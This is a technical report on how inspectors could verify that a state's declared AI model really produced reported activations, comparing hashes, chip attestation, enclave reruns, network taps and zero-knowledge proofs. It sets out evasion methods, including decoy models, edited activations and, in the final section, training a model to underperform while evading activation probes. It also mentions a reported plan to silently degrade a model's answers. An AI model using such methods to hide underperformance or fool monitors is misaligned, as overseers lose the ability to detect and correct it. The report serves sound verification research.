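If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. With 16 columns in $A$ and 16 rows in $B$, the add-on has about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The server can keep the add-on in a separate file, so the hash of the original weights still matches although the model behaves differently. If State B merges the add-on into $W$ instead, the model behaves as it does with the separate file, apart from rounding, but the hash no longer matches.

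According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic described a plan of this kind in June 2026. The system card for its Fable model stated that the company would silently degrade the model's answers when a classifier detected work on building frontier language models. It could do this with a changed prompt, a steering vector (a fixed direction added to the activations) or a small add-on. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly handing such requests to another model. All three methods can leave the main weight file untouched, and a state could apply them only to hacking tasks. State B should therefore have to register every file and instruction that the server uses. Even then, the hashes cannot prove that the server uses nothing else.

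A 1-terabyte model might be split across 16 chips, each holding 64 gigabytes, and the server may cut individual tensors into strips to fit. No single chip's memory would then contain anything that hashes to the registered value. State B can instead register its layout and a hash of each piece, which the facility can check by cutting up its own copy the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that each chip log a hash of the weights in its own memory, ideally signed by the chip, and estimates that this is one to five years away. All 16 pieces would need to match, because substituting one is enough to change the model.

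If State B updates its model every week, it needs to register 52 versions a year, and a month-long inspection will produce results for a version that is already four updates old. The European standard discussed below advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. State B could avoid retesting by making a large change in small weekly steps. Inspectors could insist that State B freeze the version in use until they finish testing it, but a state whose hackers rely on the model would probably refuse.

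Another option is to check the updates themselves. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer records hashes of each layer's weights and training state during further training. A secure enclave then loads a block of layers from some step, checks it against the recorded hashes, repeats the training steps and compares the results within a numerical tolerance. Between states, this method could show that State B produced this week's weights from last week's using the training it declared. The facility could then examine the training data for signs that State B had taught the model to hide a skill.

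### From a matching hash to authentic activations

Suppose the facility has hashed State B's file and the value matches the register. The inspectors want to conclude that the layer-40 activations came from the declared model, the one State B really uses. That takes four more premises:

1. The server loaded the file that the facility hashed.
2. The model in that file did this run.
3. The server sent the run's activations unchanged.
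4. The registered file is the model that State B really relies on.

The hash can support the premise about loading only if something checks it as the server loads the weights. Tinfoil points out that verifying a signed file after download does not protect it if someone alters the disk later. Its own system checks each block as the server reads it and returns an error if the block does not fit the registered root. These checks make loading take about 80% longer in the worst case but don't slow the model afterwards. The system stops checking once the weights are in the chip's memory. The inspectors would still need evidence that State B's server runs this checking software.

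A server can load the declared model, pass every check and then send the prompt to a different model, so a hash of the weights is no evidence that the declared model processed the prompt. *KNOX* (2026), a system for regulators who want to supervise generative models, tries to close this gap by hashing the weights once per run and recording that hash with each input and output. This binds the output to the weights, but State B could still leave the output unchanged and edit only the activations it reports. An inspection would therefore need the record to include the activations as well.

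If the facility reruns the prompt on the file it hashed and gets matching activations, the inspectors don't need to rely on the first three premises. The hash is most useful here because it stops State B from bringing the facility one model in March and another in June.

Neither a hash nor recomputation supports the premise about what State B relies on, and much of the commercial work leaves that premise out. Grace Kind divides verifiable inference into the integrity of the input, the parameters, the model and the output. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems says a customer may wonder whether the provider used the promised weights, altered how it chose tokens, or changed the answer afterwards. These lists suit a customer, who wants to know about one answer and has no reason to ask what else the provider runs.

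Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish verifying a state's declared uses of computing power from showing that it has no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for the activity of known data centres and looking for hidden ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a training run that its developer has verifiably reported, as a partial check. If all of them match, a large unreported run becomes less likely. But this is weak evidence about a model that State B's hackers keep to themselves, because the check covers only public models.

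### Signing and registering weights in 2026

A signature adds the publisher's identity to a hash. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the files have changed since. The main standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Under this standard, the publisher lists every file in a model with its hash, including the configuration and tokenizer, and signs the whole list once.

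NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue before publishing them. Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, signs each model on upload and verifies it on its own servers. In July 2026, Maruseac still described checks by model-loading software, such as PyTorch, as future work. He also said that the next major version would put other signed claims in the same file, such as that one model is a compressed copy of another.

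Official rules call for hashes mainly when weights leave the developer, even though an inspector could hash public weights without help. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes for model components that they make available to others. The documentation form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a field for a model's authenticity, which suggests a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or just a web address if the model is a service. Developers keep old versions of the form for ten years and show the form to the EU's AI Office only on request.

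Anthropic went further inside its own company in April 2026, when it set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. The prototype would sign a model's outputs so that they are "attributable to a specific set of model weights" (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). Anthropic was concerned that sophisticated attackers might break in and modify its models after training. On 19 October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal (Anthropic, 2026). The prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. It now calls the work "inference verification" because signing outputs is only one of several ways to protect them.

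*AViD Workshop 2026* had described proof of which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since an auditor could use it to check whether the running model is the one that evaluators tested. Anthropic's prototype suggests that such proof is feasible. But Anthropic built it to protect an honest host from intruders, and its update does not mention checks by outsiders or any signing of activations. If State B ran the same system, it would hold the signing keys and could sign a decoy's output as the declared model's.

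## Tying a run to the committed weights

A registered hash fixes which weights State B declared, but the inspectors still need to know that the layer-40 activations they received came from those weights. The chip that did the computation can sign a statement about it, other machines can repeat the computation, or State B can prove mathematically that it computed correctly. These approaches differ in what the inspectors must trust and what State B must expose.

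### A report signed by the chip

Attestation depends on a secret key inside the chip. A typical system works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a different key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it, so that anyone can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery.
2. As the server starts, the chip hashes each program before running it.
3. The program that runs the model works inside an enclave, where the owner's other software cannot read or change its memory. It hashes the weights as it loads them.
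4. The inspectors send a random number, and the chip signs it together with all the hashes. The random number stops State B from reusing an old report.
5. The inspectors check the signature and compare the hashes with the registered weights and with a program whose source code they have read.

If the program also hashes the prompt and every activation it sends, one signed report covers every step from loading the weight file to sending activations to the inspectors. State B could not load an altered copy of the weights or edit the activations in transit without causing a hash mismatch.

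The main attraction of enclaves is speed. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *IMMACULATE* that running a model in the enclave of Nvidia's H100 chip reduces performance by about 20%, far less than a cryptographic proof would. They note, however, that only certain Nvidia chips have enclaves, and that Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's AI chips would need a costly redesign. Ordinary processors also have enclaves, but these are often small. The test machine in *Trusting What You Cannot See* had 16 gigabytes of protected memory, while a model with 14 billion weights needs about 30 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

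State B, which owns the building, could also spend months trying to extract the chip's key. With that key, it could sign a report for any model and any activations.

Even if a chip resisted every physical attack, both sides would still have to trust whoever made it. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that users of attestation have to trust the designer, the manufacturer and the way they manage their keys. If the chip is American, a Chinese host may fear that it leaks weights to the US government. If the chip is Chinese, American inspectors may suspect that the Chinese government can sign false attestations. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own.

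### A fresh seed for each check

A chip that hashes the weights as they load will not detect later changes to them in memory. Hashing them all again takes time, so *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quicker test that runs the model once. The test is designed for small models on devices such as phones, whose owner has a reference copy.

1. The owner sends the device's enclave a random token and a secret seed.
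2. The enclave uses the seed to pick several hundred weights and changes each one in proportion to its current value. The owner makes the same changes to the reference copy.
3. Both run the changed model on the token.
4. The enclave hashes the final activations and the output probabilities, signs the hash and sends it to the owner, who compares it with the hash from the reference copy.
5. The enclave undoes the changes.

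The seed prevents an attacker with a clean copy of the model from computing the right answers in advance. Alsharkawy and colleagues found that altering 700 weights changed about 30% of the output's bits, even in the worst of 1,000 trials. Unrelated outputs would differ in 50%. The final layer has at least 512 activations, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing them all correctly.

They flipped the top bit of randomly chosen weights in two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, to see how much tampering the test would catch. One flip changed the hash about 70% of the time, and seven flips changed it every time. The whole check was up to 127 times as fast as hashing the full model.

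A joint facility could take the owner's role for State A, but the two runs would have to match bit for bit, because even a rounding difference changes a hash. The larger weakness, which a hash of the weights shares, is that State B could pass the challenge and still send the hacking tasks to a decoy. The test is better suited to an honest owner whose device a hacker has tampered with.

### Re-running a few layers in an enclave

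*Trusting What You Cannot See* offers a way around the small size of enclaves. Its system, AFTUNE, uses the enclave to check a finished run in pieces. The earlier discussion of weekly updates described how it checks training. For a single answer, it works as follows:

1. The host publishes hashes of the model's weights in advance and divides the layers into blocks of, say, four.
2. It runs the model on ordinary chips, stores the activations at the edges of each block, and sends the inspectors hashes of them.
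3. The inspectors choose a block.
4. The enclave loads that block's weights and the stored activations on either side of it, and checks them against the hashes.
5. It reruns the block from the stored input and compares the result with the stored output, allowing for numerical noise. The inspectors learn only whether the block passed.

Each block's output is the next block's input, and the first block's input follows from the prompt, so checking every block covers the whole run. If layer 40 is at the edge of a block, State B has already committed to the activations it reports. If State B removed the component along $v$ there, the enclave's rerun of the preceding block would not reproduce the edited values.

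The researchers measured the extra work on two open models:

| Model | Layers per block | Extra time to answer | Stored data per request | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 15% | 3.16 MB | 17.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 7% | 0.88 MB | 27.0 s |

Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, or ten blocks of four. If State B had retrained only one block, checking one random block per answer would have a 10% chance of selecting that block each time, and a 99% chance of selecting it at least once in 44 answers. Those 44 checks would take 20 minutes. The inspectors could also check all ten blocks of an answer they cared about in four and a half minutes.

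The allowance for noise is a weak point. The researchers searched for the smallest changes to the stored activations that would make the model choose a different token. In the usual BF16 format, many of these changes were about as small as the differences, in honest runs, between the chip that ran the model and the enclave that checked it. In 32-bit arithmetic, those differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the attack was easy to detect. The researchers therefore treat 32-bit as the minimum for checking answers. They add that a commercial provider would rarely have time to compute such a change while a customer waits, but in an inspection State B can blame the delay on a slow server.

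AFTUNE greatly reduces the amount of protected hardware that an inspection needs, but State A still has to trust the enclave, which in these tests was part of an Intel processor.

### Whether rivals can share a trusted chip

Some researchers think rival states could build a chip they both trust. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could sign statements about that data. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

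Petrie and colleagues argue that a third party could examine each side's models and report only whether they complied, but that it would be very hard to find one that every major power trusted. A device could do this job instead if its design were fully open, so that any government could audit it, and if all sides were satisfied with the security of the factories and suppliers that made it. The states could also update its rules together as they reached new agreements. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, and they expect companies that want to protect their own models to pay for much of the early development. In an inspection, such a device could sign the layer-40 activations as they left the chip.

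Cankaya recommends that researchers give this goal a very low priority. One reason is that researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only its doping, the traces of impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Because they added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, the sabotage was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Even if the design were open, State A could check every line of it and still not know whether the finished chip matched. Cankaya also cites nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

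Both approaches rely on physical security, but Petrie and colleagues need it all along the supply chain, since a flaw added in the factory could defeat their device. Cankaya needs it mainly around equipment already in the data centre. New AI chips also take years to develop, whereas Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. For an agreement in the next few years, it seems safer to assume that no single chip will satisfy both sides.

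### Machines that each side trusts separately

In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own computers. The only parts that both must trust do no computing, such as the optical splitters that copy the light in a cable. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

An earlier section described the outline: devices on the data centre's cables hash all the traffic, and a sealed room reruns samples of it, releasing a result only if the machines inside agree. For one inspection answer, the steps would be as follows:

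1. The prompt enters a group of a few hundred AI chips through a monitored cable, and the answer and activations leave the same way. A splitter sends a copy of the light to State A's hashing device.
2. The device hashes the traffic in chunks, without knowing what each chunk contains. State B receives a copy of everything the device sends out and computes the same hashes from its own records, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
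3. State B's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. It can also delay the signal by random amounts to hide patterns in its timing. A further splitter lets State A's device check that the hashes came through unchanged.
4. State B lists which hashes belong to which request.
5. State A picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.
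6. State B supplies the data behind those hashes and the settings of the run, and each side's machines compare the recorded activations with their own rerun.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same principle inside the hashing device, where processors that do not trust one another check each other's hashes. The devices should be cheap, since Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of monitoring the links between a data centre and the outside world is under 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier and harder to monitor, but that matters little in an inspection because the activations State B reports have to leave the building anyway. To check ordinary traffic the same way, the two sides would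 have to agree that State B adds a compressed activation to each request's record.

A mismatch in the room would not prove cheating, because State B may have recorded the wrong settings or the equipment may have failed. Cankaya proposes investigating such cases.

State B takes the greater risk with its secrets, because a machine built by State A would process its weights. Even a few leaked bits could matter. For example, State A's machine could deliberately give a wrong verdict. The clusters would then disagree, and the absence of a report would leak one bit. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating. The room might need only three server racks, which makes it practical to guard closely.

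State B might try to send prompts and answers around the monitored cables, for instance by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks jamming and filters could hold such hidden traffic below about a thousand bits a second, though probably not stop it completely. Picking one token out of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a thousand bits a second would carry about five million tokens a day. That is a tiny fraction of a data centre's output, but it might be enough for a small group of hackers.

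*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* addresses the same problem by measuring how much hidden information the declared traffic could carry. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it, and State B must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room for the results of undeclared work.

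With a fixed seed, numerical noise leaves roughly 20 open choices in an answer of 1,000 tokens. Those choices could hide about 20 bits, compared with 17,000 if State B could choose every token freely. At that rate, a service producing 100 billion tokens a day could still carry up to about 120 million hidden tokens. Unlike a check on a single answer, these methods limit what else State B can run, but only in the data centres that State A monitors.

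### Proving a run without repeating it

State B may refuse to let a machine built by State A handle its weights, however well both sides guard the room. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because State B computes the proof on its own machines and State A checks it on its own, so the weights never leave State B's control. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup plan that would replace the sealed room if they become good enough.

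The two sides agree in advance on the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, and State B publishes a commitment $c$ to the weights. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the proof shows that State B knows weights $W$ for which

$$\mathrm{Com}(W) = c \quad\text{and}\quad F_W(x) = y,$$

where $F_W$ is the computation that the model does with those weights. To prove this, State B already has to account for every layer's activations, which are part of the secret data behind the proof. Adding layer 40 to the statement only means making some of that data public. If $h$ is the reported activation, $F^{1\text{–}40}_W$ is the first 40 layers and $F^{41+}_W$ is the rest, the proof shows that

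$$\mathrm{Com}(W) = c, \qquad F^{1\text{–}40}_W(x) = h, \qquad F^{41+}_W(h) = y.$$

State B could not edit $h$ without breaking one of these equations. If the inspectors needed only the activations, State B could stop the proof at layer 40 and save much of the work, but then a decoy could write the answer. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs built one layer at a time, which would make it easy to stop the proof or reveal values at a chosen layer. Its measurements cover only very small models, and its times for GPT-2 on GPUs are projections.

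Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose State B says that it has multiplied two matrices and got a third:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

State A picks a random vector, say (1, 2), after State B has fixed its answer. Multiplying it by the second matrix gives (17, 23), and multiplying that by the first gives (63, 143). The reported result times (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so the answer passes. If State B had reported 51 instead of 50, the reported result times (1, 2) would have been (63, 145), and the answer would have failed. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications and the check about 50 million. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check that work on commitments, so State A never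 sees the matrices. For steps that are not matrix multiplications, the prover typically shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

### How long a proof takes in 2026

These proofs used to take far too long for language models. Cankaya reports that ZKML, a 2024 system, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with 81 million weights. zkLLM, from the same year, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights.

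Newer systems are much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of a generated answer, whereas earlier work covered one token or only part of the computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, reports the time to prove a 512-token run for models of very different sizes. *Sable* (2026), published in November, is the fastest of the three.

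| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepProve* | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute |
| *DeepProve* | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125 billion weights | 16 seconds for 512 tokens |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens |

Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over many machines, and checking their proofs took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. In *zkLLMPoT*, proving time grew much more slowly than model size, with a model 104 times as large taking only 8.3 times as long.

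*Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because *Sable* used a faster chip. Its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so State B could not safely hand them over. FlashProve hides the weights and takes 0.56 picoseconds for each weight the model uses on a token, according to *Sable*'s comparison. FlashProve's tests used texts of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts take more time per token because the attention step grows.

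A company called Attestable has reported a similar speed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives the company's figure as 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, or about 0.6 picoseconds per weight per token. As of 12 August, Attestable had not said which proof system it uses, so nobody outside the company could judge whether a dishonest host might forge a proof. State A therefore could not rely on one.

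At these speeds, computing time is no longer a good reason to refuse proofs in an inspection. If State B's model uses 50 billion weights per token, proving a 1,000-token answer at FlashProve's rate would take 28 seconds. Ten thousand such answers would take one chip a little over three days, or ten chips about eight hours. Committing to the weights takes longer than proving an answer. In *zkLLMPoT*, it took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, so a model with a trillion would need about a day and a half. State B would have to do this only once for each version of the model. The commitment differs from the ordinary file hash that State B registered, so a joint facility should compute both from the same file.

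Proof systems work with whole numbers while AI chips work with rounded fractions, so a proof may cover a slightly different computation from the one the server ran. The difference can be small. Cankaya reports that zkLLM's approximations raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.036 to 7.049. The inspectors can avoid the problem by asking for the activations from the proved computation itself. They then don't have to allow for noise, which could hide an edit.

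Guo and colleagues deal with rounding differently. Their host proves how far its scores were from those of a full-precision version of the model, and the auditor looks at the distribution of these distances over many answers. The host has to do this for only a small random sample of answers, so the system slows the service by about 1%. But they assume a host that cheats on at least a tenth of its requests, cannot recognise the auditor's requests, and won't use methods that cost more than honest service. State B violates the last two assumptions, and it might falsify far fewer than a tenth of the answers.

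Proofs also require State B to reveal the model's architecture, which it may consider secret. Cankaya notes that a method exists for hiding most of the architecture of image-recognition networks. New architectures should be less of an obstacle, since *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assembles proofs from reusable parts that do not depend on the architecture.

### Proofs about weights that nobody has seen

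A valid proof ties the activations to the committed weights, but it does not show that those weights amount to the model State B claims to have. Gong, Liu and Li, in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, show that a provider can declare a large model, commit to weights that do the work of a much smaller one, and still produce valid proofs for every answer. The attack works without breaking the cryptography, because the proof establishes that the committed weights produce the answer but not how much computation the model needs.

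Gong and colleagues describe a company that exaggerates the size of its model to attract customers or charge more. State B has little reason to make its model look more impressive, but it might want to justify having a large data centre. It could declare a huge model that secretly needed only a tenth of the expected computing power, then give the rest to its hackers while still passing every proof.

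The attack does not work when the weights can be checked against an independent reference, as with a public model. A hash that State B registered itself is not independent, because State B chose the file. Attestation and recomputation would also miss the attack, since both would confirm that the hollow model ran. A joint facility that holds the file could test for a hollow model, for example by removing parts of it one at a time to see whether the answers change. That test is impossible if State B insists on zero-knowledge proofs so that nobody else handles its weights.

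## What a passed or failed check justifies

If the joint facility reruns one of State B's hacking answers and the result does not match the layer-40 activations that State B committed to, State B may have edited them, but there are other possible causes. State B may have updated its software without telling anyone, moved the job to another chip or logged the wrong batch size. The facility's comparison program could have a bug, or the two sides could have applied the agreed rounding rule differently. Cankaya also lists cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a chip. The size of the mismatch may not distinguish an edit from these other causes, since a change of CUDA version can move hidden states about as far as such an edit would.

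### How much one alarm proves

Suppose State B falsifies 1 session in 1,000, the check detects 95% of falsified sessions, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of honest ones. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 are false and produce 95 alarms. The other 99,900 are honest and produce 999 alarms. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right:

$$P(\text{falsified}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999}\approx 9\%.$$

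This result depends heavily on the assumption that State B falsifies 1 session in 1,000. An analyst in State A who believes the rate is 1 in 10 would calculate a 91% probability of falsification from the same alarm. Both calculations are correct, and neither government can show by measurement which rate is right, because nobody has a record of how often rival states falsify activations. The two governments could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether State B cheated.

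Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the first calculation gives 90%. But the inspectors would need about 30,000 honest runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Liu's threshold is based on 112 runs.

### Two alarms with one cause

Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to 95 to 999 after one alarm, and reach about 9 to 1 after two, a probability of about 90%.

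A second token from the same session is not an independent check, because whatever disturbed the first token probably disturbed the second. Liu measured this on 64 honest runs in 16 groups. Each group covered four token positions with the same number format, attention code and random seed. The scores at different positions had a correlation of 0.88.

Liu then simulated honest sessions in which each position had a 1% chance of a false alarm. With two positions, at least one raised an alarm in 1.5% of sessions, compared with 2.0% if the positions had been independent. Both therefore raised one in $1+1-1.5=0.5\%$ of sessions, so when one position raises a false alarm, the other does too about half the time. This correlation means that fewer honest sessions have an alarm, but it also makes a second alarm weaker confirmation of the first.

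In the earlier example, about 500 honest sessions and at most 95 falsified ones would now produce double alarms. A double alarm would therefore be correct at most 16% of the time, compared with 90% for independent checks.

A second check is more useful if it changes the conditions that might cause the same error in both checks. The facility could use a different day, a different chip, the other side's machines or a different method, such as a comparison with separate access. These changes don't help if the cause of the error persists. For example, a software version missing from the agreed list would trigger an alarm every day until someone noticed the omission.

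### Looking for the cause

The facility can try to reproduce the mismatch instead of counting alarms. Cankaya found that rounding differences from separate causes roughly add up, so removing one cause at a time kept shrinking the remaining error. An investigator could start with the two largest causes, the number format and then the attention code, before trying the chip and the batch size. If some combination of settings reproduces State B's activations bit for bit, the activations are almost certainly genuine and the log is wrong.

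A wrong log can be serious even when the activations are genuine. Suppose State B logged a batch of 8 requests, but the activations match only a batch of 32. The server was also processing 24 requests that State B did not report. Cankaya lists unreported requests among the ways to hide computation. The activations carry no trace of the extra requests if State B uses software whose results do not depend on batch size, which also makes recomputation simpler. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that does leave a trace.

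If no setup reproduces the activations, the inspectors can look at which answers fail. An update or a new chip should affect ordinary answers as well as answers to hacking tasks, so the facility can open ordinary answers of similar length that the same machine produced in the same hour. If those match exactly and only the hacking answers fail, an update is a poor explanation.

### Cheating only when nobody will notice

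Inspectors also care about how a check changes State B's behaviour. Cryptographers traditionally designed protocols either for participants who follow the rules but snoop, or for participants who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) described a third kind, the covert adversary, which will cheat but does not want to be caught. They argued that this fits many business, political and diplomatic settings, where exposure embarrasses the cheater and damages its reputation.

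A protocol for covert adversaries allows some cheating to succeed, but guarantees that the honest parties detect cheating with a certain probability, called the deterrence factor $\varepsilon$. If a cheating strategy could succeed with probability $p$, they detect it with probability at least $\varepsilon p$. The factor $p$ is necessary because if a party cheats in one session out of 100, the others have nothing to detect in the remaining 99.

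Accepting this weaker guarantee saves a lot of computation. In the main protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies are enough for $\varepsilon = 1/2$, and ten are enough for about 9/10.

Cankaya's condition for rival states is that the chance of detection times the loss from exposure must exceed the expected gain. If State B would gain 10 by concealing its hacking model and lose 100 if exposed, the chance of detection must exceed 10%. However, Cankaya notes that a state can build a replica of the inspection system and rehearse in secret. It would then use only the methods that had worked reliably, so detection rates from published tests may be too high.

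The gain and the penalty are harder to estimate than the chance of detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. These could come from world opinion, or from the injured country's political reaction or military measures. Ikle distinguished measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that go further. The first kind would take away State B's gain but add little penalty, so State B might still think cheating was worth trying.

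The model also assumes that there are no false accusations, which activation checks don't guarantee. Aumann and Lindell's definition lets honest parties announce that someone cheated only if that party really did. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate breaks this rule about once in every 100 honest sessions. If State A punishes every alarm, State B will sometimes be punished even when it is honest, which weakens its reason to stay honest. If State A accepts "software fault" as an excuse nine times in ten, a 95% chance of detection becomes a 9.5% chance of punishment, which is too low to deter State B in the example above.

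Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling a malfunction from a deliberate violation the attribution problem. A host that knows it can blame a malfunction has less to fear from a failed check, while a verifier that treats every bug as a deliberate violation will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the confident but wrong assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure with increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, ending in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves its design open and asks arms control specialists for help.

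### What the two sides must settle in advance

**Who starts an investigation.** AMC Insights (2026) observes that states have historically not called for formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. It recommends automatic triggers, so that nobody has to make an accusation. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves challenge inspections. The council's proactive decisions require consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. For activations, any unexplained mismatch on a hacking task could automatically send the answer to the next stage.

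If the two sides agree to ignore failures in up to 1% of 10,000 answers, State B can falsify 100 of them, and the earlier example needed only 20 false hacking answers. The inspectors could accept some failures on ordinary tasks but investigate every failure on the most important ones.

State B should have to preserve the committed activations, the log and the exact software, starting from the moment of an alarm, because a routine update could otherwise erase what would explain the alarm. The agreement also has to cover refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation in that case, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the rules could make refusal itself a violation.

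Each further stage exposes more of State B's system, which gives State A a reason to raise doubtful alarms. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a loop in which fear of espionage limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and doubt leads to demands for more access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

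The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes compliance as a judgement that governments make at the political level, and recommends standing arrangements for consultation, clarification and settling disputes. Better evidence can leave governments less to judge. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, a party that catches a cheat cannot prove the cheating to an outsider. *Calling Out Cheaters*, from 2012, adds a certificate that the victim can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party.

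An inspection could partly copy this. If State B signs each Merkle root and each activation it opens, anyone can confirm that an opened value contradicts the root. But outsiders cannot repeat a rerun without the weights, so they would have to trust the facility if it reported a mismatch with one.

Daley recommends a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspended market access. Speed matters because a finding made after State B has copied the model elsewhere is too late to serve as a warning.

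### When every check passes

With the same figures, a pass lowers the chance that a session is false from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. For the analyst who started at 1 in 10, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

These results assume that the check detects cheating 95% of the time, whatever method State B uses. But a check that examines only activations, for example, cannot detect a parallel run. If State B uses a method the check cannot detect, a pass is as likely as it would be from an honest host, so the analyst's estimate should stay at 10%. Inspectors should keep a separate estimate for each method of cheating, and passes, even repeated ones, should lower only the estimates for methods the check covers.

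### Genuine activations from a model trained to mislead

State B can also make the probe fail without sending a false number. It could train the declared model with an extra penalty whenever a probe detects signs that the model is holding back:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on the task}+\lambda\,(\text{probe score})^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total, and one way to do so is to keep the underperformance but represent it in a form the probe does not detect.

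The edit described earlier and this training can both bring the probe's reading close to zero. The edit falsifies the reported activations, and recomputation exposes it. After the training, the reported activations are accurate, but the model's internal states are themselves misleading. A rerun on the declared weights would match bit for bit, a zero-knowledge proof would be valid, and the registered hash would be correct. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that a model and its outputs were generated as claimed from verifying that the model has the required properties, and authenticity checks address only the first.

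Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is a practical concern. Researchers trained open models to keep a behaviour while evading probes that look for it in their activations, in some cases including probes not used in the training. The results varied with the probe, the behaviour and the training method. None of the experiments had a state's resources, so they are a poor guide to the most that State B could achieve. State B could also produce this effect unintentionally, because a developer that uses a probe during training to discourage deception can end up teaching the model to evade the probe.

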